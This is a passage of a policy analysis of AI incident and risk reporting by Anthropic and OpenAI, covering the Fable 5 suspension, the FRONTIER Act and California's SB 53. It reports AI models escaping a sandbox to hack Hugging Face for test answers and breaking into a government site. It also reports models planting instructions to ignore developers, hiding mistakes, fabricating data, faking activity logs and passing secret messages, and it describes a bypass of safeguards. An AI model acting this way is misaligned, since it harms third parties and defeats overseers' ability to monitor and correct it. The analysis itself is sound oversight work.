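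Anthropic's old policy made a firmer promise to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2, its name for a basic set of safeguards. Anthropic would have had to do so even if its filters worked well, because the need for them was the trigger. The current policy has no equivalent, although Anthropic says that it deals with legal requirements in separate documents. Governments can instead read the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, which state whether the company believes it has crossed a threshold. If Anthropic decides that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. These documents contain much more information than a short notice would, but they arrive later, and Anthropic removes sensitive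 passages that a regulator might need.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with AI laws, has a procedure for reporting incidents to the authorities. When something goes wrong, staff determine whether the law requires a report or some other outreach is advisable. Crossing a risk threshold is not an incident in this sense, so the procedure would not necessarily cover it.

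Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how members use the agreement. On paper, it could let a rival company learn of a dangerous model before any government does.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

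On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It told a reporter at Axios, which published *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI made its own announcement the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company said it would work with government agencies to test the model, but did not say whether it had already told any of them about its conclusion.

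OpenAI then gathered more evidence, which it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws during the test. Working with experts, Astra also built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September.

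OpenAI's framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company continued some Astra training under stricter security rules, but paused Astra work that did not meet them and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it announced the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. Astra was therefore never officially a Critical model without adequate safeguards, although for more than three weeks OpenAI had been unable to rule that out.

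In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitoring have to catch the rest, about one request in twelve. OpenAI had released the model by 22 September, with limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

The first announcement came within a day, about as fast as an aircraft maker must report a dangerous defect. The finding also burdened OpenAI, which estimated that its new monitoring would need roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. But announcing that a model may be too powerful to release is also good advertising. Companies probably find it easier to publicise a new ability than a failed safeguard.

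### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic considers its fourth threshold crossed if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates AI progress, which it defines as doubling the previous rate so that two years of progress happen in one. In the company's example, a 3-fold increase in computing power and a 3-fold gain in efficiency make 9-fold progress in a year, so doubling the rate would mean 81-fold progress (9 × 9) in a year.

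The new rate has to be double two different baselines. If $g$ is the yearly factor that Anthropic observes or expects, the condition is roughly

$$g \geq \max(g_e, g_f)^2$$

Here $g_e$ is the factor the company would expect without significant help from AI, and $g_f$ is the fastest it sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and that the trend will lead to even faster progress.

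In the autumn of 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had done so, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The previous day it had published a technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. There it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole.

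Outsiders thought Anthropic had been slow. METR had seen a private version of the company's August risk report and other confidential data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz disputed the rating of Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. But that estimate was for a later internal model, and METR tested a version of Mythos's underlying model that was stronger at research than the released one.

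METR had access similar to a bank examiner's, but it could also publish its disagreement. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review, which may be private, whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. It also requires a published review if a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report omits so much that readers could not assess the risk. Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. The company promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures and it has not matched them.

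OpenAI sets different thresholds for AI research. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it is as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer. One test for the Critical level is whether progress stays five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. If a regulator used each company's own threshold as the reporting trigger, the two companies would report at different stages, and a company could delay its report by choosing a looser definition.

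### Rewriting a threshold before crossing it

Anthropic clarified its research threshold twice in 2026, and both times it ruled out an interpretation under which it would probably have reached the threshold sooner. In April it specified that AI had to double the rate of progress, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Twice the research effort usually yields less than twice the progress. In July it specified that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall rate of progress constant.

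Suppose progress ran at 9-fold a year before AI helped much, and a chip shortage would now cut it to 3-fold without AI's help, but AI brings it back to 9-fold. AI has doubled the rate, because one year now brings as much progress as two years would at 3-fold. Yet progress would have to reach 81-fold a year to cross Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration, whereas a steady trend may continue. This is reasonable, but if the shortage ended and AI's contribution stayed the same, progress could jump from 9-fold to 81-fold a year, and a regulator would want to know about that beforehand.

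The July version took effect a week before the date METR's finding applies to. Whatever the motive, the change did not keep Anthropic below the threshold for long. The company announced in November that it had crossed the threshold.

Early thresholds needed revision. In 2023 Anthropic planned to add safeguards when a model could copy itself and survive on its own. A year later it concluded that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not require those safeguards, and made it a prompt for further testing instead. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished its tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. Other changes made the policy stricter, such as a new threshold added in March 2025 for models that could help state weapons programmes.

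Nobody had seen a model close to these thresholds when the companies first wrote them, so it makes sense to revise definitions that prove bad. But a company learns most about a threshold's flaws as its models approach it, which is also when the company has the strongest commercial reason to move it.

The largest change was in what happens after a model crosses a threshold. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that if careful companies stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on, though he credited it with admitting the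 change in advance. OpenAI has kept a similar option since 2025. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it announces the change publicly, and that it stays more protective than the rival.

OpenAI has been slower to revise its thresholds. In April 2025 it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. By 18 August 2026 it was still planning the rewrite, and two weeks later it rated Astra using the 2025 definition. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the framework dates from 2023.

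Anthropic publishes each new version of its risk thresholds with a list of changes, so outsiders can see what changed, but only after the company has decided on it. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors could not see the bank change its risk model at all. A regulator that relied on companies' own thresholds could ask for notice of each proposed change, and for results under both the old and the new wording for some months after the change.

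### Models already on sale

OpenAI rated Astra before releasing it, and Anthropic based its November announcement on models it had not yet built, so neither was raising the rating of a model that customers were already using. METR's finding about July comes closest to such a case, since Anthropic's risk reports cover all its publicly released models as well as some internal ones. But METR, an outside group, found only that the models had plausibly crossed a risk threshold, and Anthropic disagreed.

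After the July break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, OpenAI designed a test to see whether a model given very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. With its usual safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This was worrying, but OpenAI's ratings measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do, so the result gave the company no reason under its framework to move GPT-5.6 Sol above High.

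Anthropic and OpenAI both have procedures that could lead to a higher risk rating after a model's release. Anthropic reassesses its released models in each Risk Report. OpenAI treats any test score as a minimum and reopens its assessment if it makes a significant change, such as letting customers fine-tune the model. For its most capable models covered by EU law, OpenAI also decides every six months whether its risk documents need updating. It can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, even though customers may keep using the old one.

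### How companies reported break-ins

After one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics, the company waited a month to tell the government, and then did so by emailing an inbox for general public enquiries. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation.

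The EU's requirement that software makers report in stages is a good answer to this problem. An early warning would have needed little more than the website's name and the fact that an agent had got in, and the explanation could have followed weeks later. The choice of inbox suggests that OpenAI also lacked a contact in the Australian government. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that it had set up contact points with relevant government agencies and a 24-hour communication protocol for particular kinds of risk. This is only the company's own account, but such an arrangement requires few resources.

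Google took longer to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. It waited nearly two months, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Fischer and Presta note that no U.S. federal law clearly requires companies to report such events.

In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a process for voluntarily publishing incidents, according to Asianet Newsable, which cites Axios's reporting. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and the company's safety and alignment teams assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI gives itself six business days to publish a case that is ready for disclosure and twelve to publish one that needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations can take longer, particularly if they involve other organisations.

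OpenAI published six cases at the start, the oldest from the previous October. In one, an unreleased model related to Astra had put instructions to ignore its developers in 27 of the summaries it kept of its own work. Models in training had hidden mistakes and made up missing historical data. One model had searched public code for other people's access keys and, when it couldn't find the information it wanted, made up a set of company earnings. Others had passed messages to each other through an internal software store, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

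None of these cases appears to have injured anyone, so rules that required reports only after harm would have missed them. Employees who see odd behaviour are also a better source of reports than customers, who may never notice it. But OpenAI's own staff choose which track a case goes into, and that determines its deadline. The Medicare break-in involved another organisation and needed a long investigation, so it would probably have gone into the track that has no deadline.

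## The June 2026 suspension of two released Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to two models it had released three days earlier. Officials acted because Amazon had told them privately that it had found a way past one model's safeguards. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it shut the models off for everyone. The department lifted the order 18 days later. Nobody had altered the models between their release and the order, and Anthropic knew of no harm from the weakness Amazon reported. No federal procedure existed for reporting such a weakness, checking the report or deciding what should follow.

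### The release

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted organisations that would use it to find and repair weaknesses in software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went on general sale on Tuesday 9 June. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that appear to seek or give help with hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set these classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a margin of safety.

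Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release to the general public without such protections. A weak model can give only limited help even if its safeguards fail, so the case for selling Fable 5 depended on its safeguards to an unusual degree.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes thousands of hours of attempts by the US government, the UK's AISI, private firms and Anthropic staff to defeat those safeguards before release. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected people to find narrower ones, and had said so at launch.

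Anthropic and the government disagree about what the government had agreed to. Anthropic says it received explicit approval to release Fable 5, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that President Trump signed on 2 June. But that order set up only a voluntary scheme, which agencies had until August to design.

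### Amazon's warning

Amazon was an early member of Glasswing and has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 just after its release, got past the safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. The government learned of the finding almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat it posed to banks. Jassy called Bessent the same day and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

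At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Independent findings from these companies would have been much stronger evidence than calls about Amazon's finding, but it is unclear whether they had found anything themselves. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that they had also found a workaround, while Anthropic understood that the government had received only one workaround.

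The administration already distrusted Anthropic. A few weeks earlier, it had threatened export controls after learning that a foreign company with alleged links to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic then cut off the company's access. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that suspected Chinese access was another motive for the June order. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised the subject when it discussed the bypass with the company. Amazon's report set off the order, but the same report about a company that officials trusted might have led to private talks instead.

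### The order

Officials asked the National Security Agency to help review the finding. The agency said it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026). The review can't have taken more than a day.

Accounts of what happened on Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no further details. The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

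Lutnick's letter relied on export law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and that it does this fairly often for computer chips bound for China. Lutnick's letter went much further because it covered every foreign national in the world. American law treats transferring controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

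The legal basis was uncertain. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the department had never used this power, which comes from a 2018 act, and that experts doubted whether remote use of a model counts as an export. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

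Reuters and Bloomberg both saw the letter but described its reasoning differently. Reuters reported that the letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) said that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Both descriptions can be accurate if the letter named a danger without explaining why officials thought Fable 5 had created it. Anthropic said that the letter contained no specific details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

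### The dispute over the weakness

David Sacks, a presidential adviser, gave the administration's case the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass giving access to a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that it received no details to act on in the first call.

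Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass had not given anyone a dangerous ability. It said on the night of the order that Fable 5 had identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. It also argued that withdrawing a model on these grounds would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, which suggests that Anthropic is right about this.

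Anthropic published fuller test results on 30 June. Several less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own Haiku 4.5 and two OpenAI models. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

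The NSA and Anthropic may both have been right, because they considered different questions. The NSA considered whether anyone could get past the safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had done. Anthropic looked at what the researchers had obtained that way, which was apparently nothing new. The decision to withdraw the model depended on whether the same method would also unlock the difficult attacks that only a Mythos-class model could carry out, and results on easy vulnerabilities are weak evidence about that. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but the tests it described were of the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

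Officials also had a reason to treat this bypass differently from one in a rival's product. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. On that view, the seriousness of a bypass depends on the capabilities that the safeguards block. But officials needed evidence that Amazon's method gave access to those capabilities, and they have published none.

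### Who knew, and when

Amazon, Anthropic, the NSA, a few senior officials and perhaps five other companies knew about the weakness before the order. Customers learned that something was wrong when Fable 5 stopped working. The government published neither the order nor its reasons, so the public account comes from Anthropic's statements, leaks and posts by an adviser.

A company that reports a fault to a regulator in confidence usually gets some time to fix it before its customers hear. In this case, the follow-up was so drastic that it publicised the problem, while the secrecy kept other developers from learning what standard their own models would have to meet. Just Security suggested that the department could have issued public guidance on the threat, the remedy and the chance of similar restrictions for others, none of which would have required it to describe the technique.

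Amazon had no protection either. Axios reported Amazon's role the day after the shutdown, and one Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking the company had "snitched". As an investor in Anthropic, Amazon stood to lose from the order, which makes its warning more credible than a competitor's would have been. The next company to find a weakness in a partner's model may hesitate to tell an official. NASA's reporting system removes names to prevent such hesitation, and even a rule against officials identifying outside sources would have helped.

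### How the order ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. They met officials from the Commerce Department and the national cyber director on Monday 15 June, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled, according to Herrera and Nolan. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of named organisations. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government could check who would have it. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

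Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, working with the government, to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says that the classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of cases and that the remainder yield too little detail to help an attacker. The second claim matters as much as the first. If a filter stopped exactly 99% of attempts, and each attempt were independent of the others, someone who tried 100 times would get through at least once with a probability of

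$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic's monitoring should detect a hundred of them in a row. But a regulator could not tell from the 99% figure alone how safe the model was. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has an interest in this description, but it would have been risky to misquote CAISI in the week that the Commerce Department lifted the order. If CAISI did rate the old safeguards so highly, its researchers may have doubted that the original order was necessary. Accounts of the 12 June decision do not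 mention them.

In his final letter, seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to tell the government about any malicious activity and to work with it on protocols for these and future models. He reserved the right to demand licences again if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised publicly to notify officials when it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, and to let government partners test the safeguards it builds in response.

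These promises partly replace one that Anthropic had removed from its policy, to notify the government when a model's abilities required stronger protection. Unlike the old promise, they cover safeguard failures. They don't clearly cover a released model that becomes more capable because outsiders have built better tools for it.

"Significant" needs a definition, and Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. They propose to score each jailbreak on four criteria:

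- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find or obtain it

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two criteria, but officials would presumably have scored it high on the first. A shared scale would not have settled that disagreement, but it would have shown which test to run. The first criterion also has a drawback for a regulator, because it compares a bypass with whatever is already available. As other models improve, the same bypass of the same model will score lower, even though it helps an attacker just as much.

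### Federal reporting before and after June

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to give the federal government information, including the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), does not require incident reporting. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could let the government examine powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. It also gave officials 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Neither deadline had passed by 12 June, and neither scheme was designed to receive reports that a model already on sale had become riskier. The order's section on frontier models says that it does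 not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences under a different law.

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused on safety assessments by internal and external auditors, and says it leaves room for later regulation. AP mentions no commitment to tell the government when a model's risk rises. An auditor might find a failed safeguard, but that would help the government only if the auditor or the company had agreed to report it.

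### The FRONTIER Act

The nearest thing to a federal reporting channel is a bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and require developers to report critical safety incidents to that official, within 72 hours. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines such an incident as one of four events:

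- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or modification of them
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of the model
- deception by the model that undermines its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

Amazon's finding fits none of these. Developers above a certain size would also have to report catastrophic risk arising from their models (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The bill defines that as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have contributed in one of several ways, such as by giving help with a cyberweapon when that help is "not publicly available". Anthropic would probably have said that help from eight other models is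 publicly available and concluded, as Boeing did about its faulty alert, that it did not have to file a report.

An outsider might have filed instead. Within 180 days of becoming law, the bill would set up a confidential channel for reporting incidents, open to the public as well as developers (PolicyRisk, 2026). With such a channel, Amazon would not have needed a chance conversation with the White House. The confidentiality would have limits, though. The exemption from freedom of information requests that PolicyRisk describes covers the assessments that outside verifiers send to the government, not incident reports. State attorneys general could also choose to receive reports, so more offices could hold them.

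The largest developers would have to hire one of these government-licensed verifiers, which would have access to their unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model. The table compares such a suspension order with the June letter.

| | Letter of 12 June 2026 | Emergency order under the bill as introduced |
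|---|---|---|
| Basis | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence, without specifics | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or a preliminary one for a provisional order |
| Notice | 90 minutes, on Anthropic's account | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close |
| Duration | "Until further notice" | 45 days if provisional and 90 if final, renewable only on a new finding |
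| Challenge | Anthropic negotiated | Expedited hearing at which the department must justify the order, then the federal courts |
| Who receives it | Anthropic | The developer and Congress |

The bill would make this the only way for a federal body to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But a future commerce secretary might still use export law by arguing that access by foreign spies, the danger cited in Lutnick's letter, is a different kind of risk.

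The House has not voted on the bill, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September Obernolte told Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) that he hoped for a hearing in November. The July version would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on developers, and the sponsors aimed this clause at existing laws such as California's, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would let stronger state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), but the full text had not appeared ten days later. The revised bill would also let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards (Broadband Breakfast, *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?*, 2026). That power would have suited the Fable 5 case better than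 a suspension, because the administration said it wanted a fix. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

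## California's confidential AI incident reports and risk summaries

California already runs a reporting channel like the one the FRONTIER Act would create nationwide. Under Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, developers of the most powerful AI models must report certain incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The largest developers must also send it regular summaries of some of the risks they have assessed. The public cannot obtain either. However, the duty to report incidents begins late. An official told legislators that the best-known AI accident of 2026 had not triggered it.

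### What developers must send

California's SB 53 covers frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than $10^{26}$ calculations. That total includes any later training by the developer, according to the text in the AGORA archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

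Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, which is any of four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

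California defines a catastrophic risk much as the FRONTIER Act does, with the same thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute to the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The FRONTIER Act's list of incidents is also almost the same as California's, but as introduced the bill would cover stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody had been hurt.

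The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The EU requires software makers to provide more information than this within 72 hours, and California does not require a fuller report later.

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Read literally, this deadline applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident. If a gang stole a model's weights and had not yet used them, the theft would not count as one because nobody would have been hurt, so neither deadline would apply.

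The other channel applies only to large developers, who must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their models, even if no incident has occurred. Internal use means a company's own work with a model, such as writing code or testing, and often starts months before customers can buy the model.

| | Critical safety incident report | Summary of risk from internal use |
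|---|---|---|
| Who must file | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
| What triggers it | One of the four events | The developer's own risk assessment |
| When | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
| Required contents | Four items | A summary, with no list of items |
| Who outside Cal OES may receive it | The Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies | The act names nobody |
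| Covered by the yearly report | Yes, anonymised | No |

The law sets no minimum standard for the assessments behind these summaries. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that a duty of this kind gives companies a reason to assess their risks less often or less rigorously, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis from the research group LawAI.

### Who may see the reports

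SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports from the California Public Records Act, whereas no law had made the FDA's stapler spreadsheets secret. The state constitution required the legislature to justify the exemption, and the legislature said the documents might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

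That reason is stronger for the summaries, which may describe weaknesses in a company's controls, than for a four-item incident report. It also mostly supports delaying publication, but the exemption has no end date.

Cal OES and the attorney general may share incident reports, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Even the copies lawmakers receive may be redacted, according to CalMatters (2025). Cal OES must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Arnold and Llerena find restrictions like this confusing. They argue that assessments of unreleased models are probably the best source of information about national security threats, which the federal government would have to act on.

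Unlike the federal law on cyber incidents, the act does not bar officials from using a report against the company that filed it, or bar private plaintiffs from seeking it in a lawsuit. A California developer worried about litigation therefore has a reason to put little detail in its short and plain statement.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* has a column for links to each year's report, so the public will probably be able to read them. The attorney general must produce a similar report about whistleblowers.

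A large developer that fails to report an incident or file a summary faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU's software law allows fines of up to 2.5%. Frontier developers below the threshold must also report incidents, but the act sets no penalty if they don't.

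The same penalty applies to a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, which could turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. If a framework said the company would notify a government whenever a model crossed a threshold, as Anthropic's policy once did, failing to do so would be a violation. Google DeepMind's promise to notify has so many conditions that the attorney general would struggle to prove a breach. The penalty also gives companies a reason not to make such promises, which the law doesn't require.

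### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California, according to Arnold and Llerena. An event outside the definition in one state is therefore outside it in all three. The main difference is that Illinois was the first state to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An auditor might notice a failure that the company had overlooked or explained away, but the company would have to report it as an incident only if it met the definition.

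California also lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. There is no such federal rule yet.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off their usual safety filters and confined them to an environment it believed was cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and an unreleased model. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing for legislators, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI said five days later its models were responsible.

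Nobody was injured and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so the incident did not fit any of the three categories that require harm, even though OpenAI had clearly lost control of its models in the ordinary sense. That left only the deception category, and Arnold and Llerena examined each of its elements later that month.

The first element is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. The models had evaded OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they might just have used every means available, and Arnold and Llerena pointed out that the public accounts did not show whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. Evidence published since then makes this element easier to meet. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes a late-August report in which METR and Redwood Research,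 another safety research organisation, found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Developers use such logs for monitoring, so faking them looks like the relevant kind of deception.

The next element requires the deception to have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* argues that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the law's wording better, and KQED's would let a developer avoid reporting almost anything that happened during a test.

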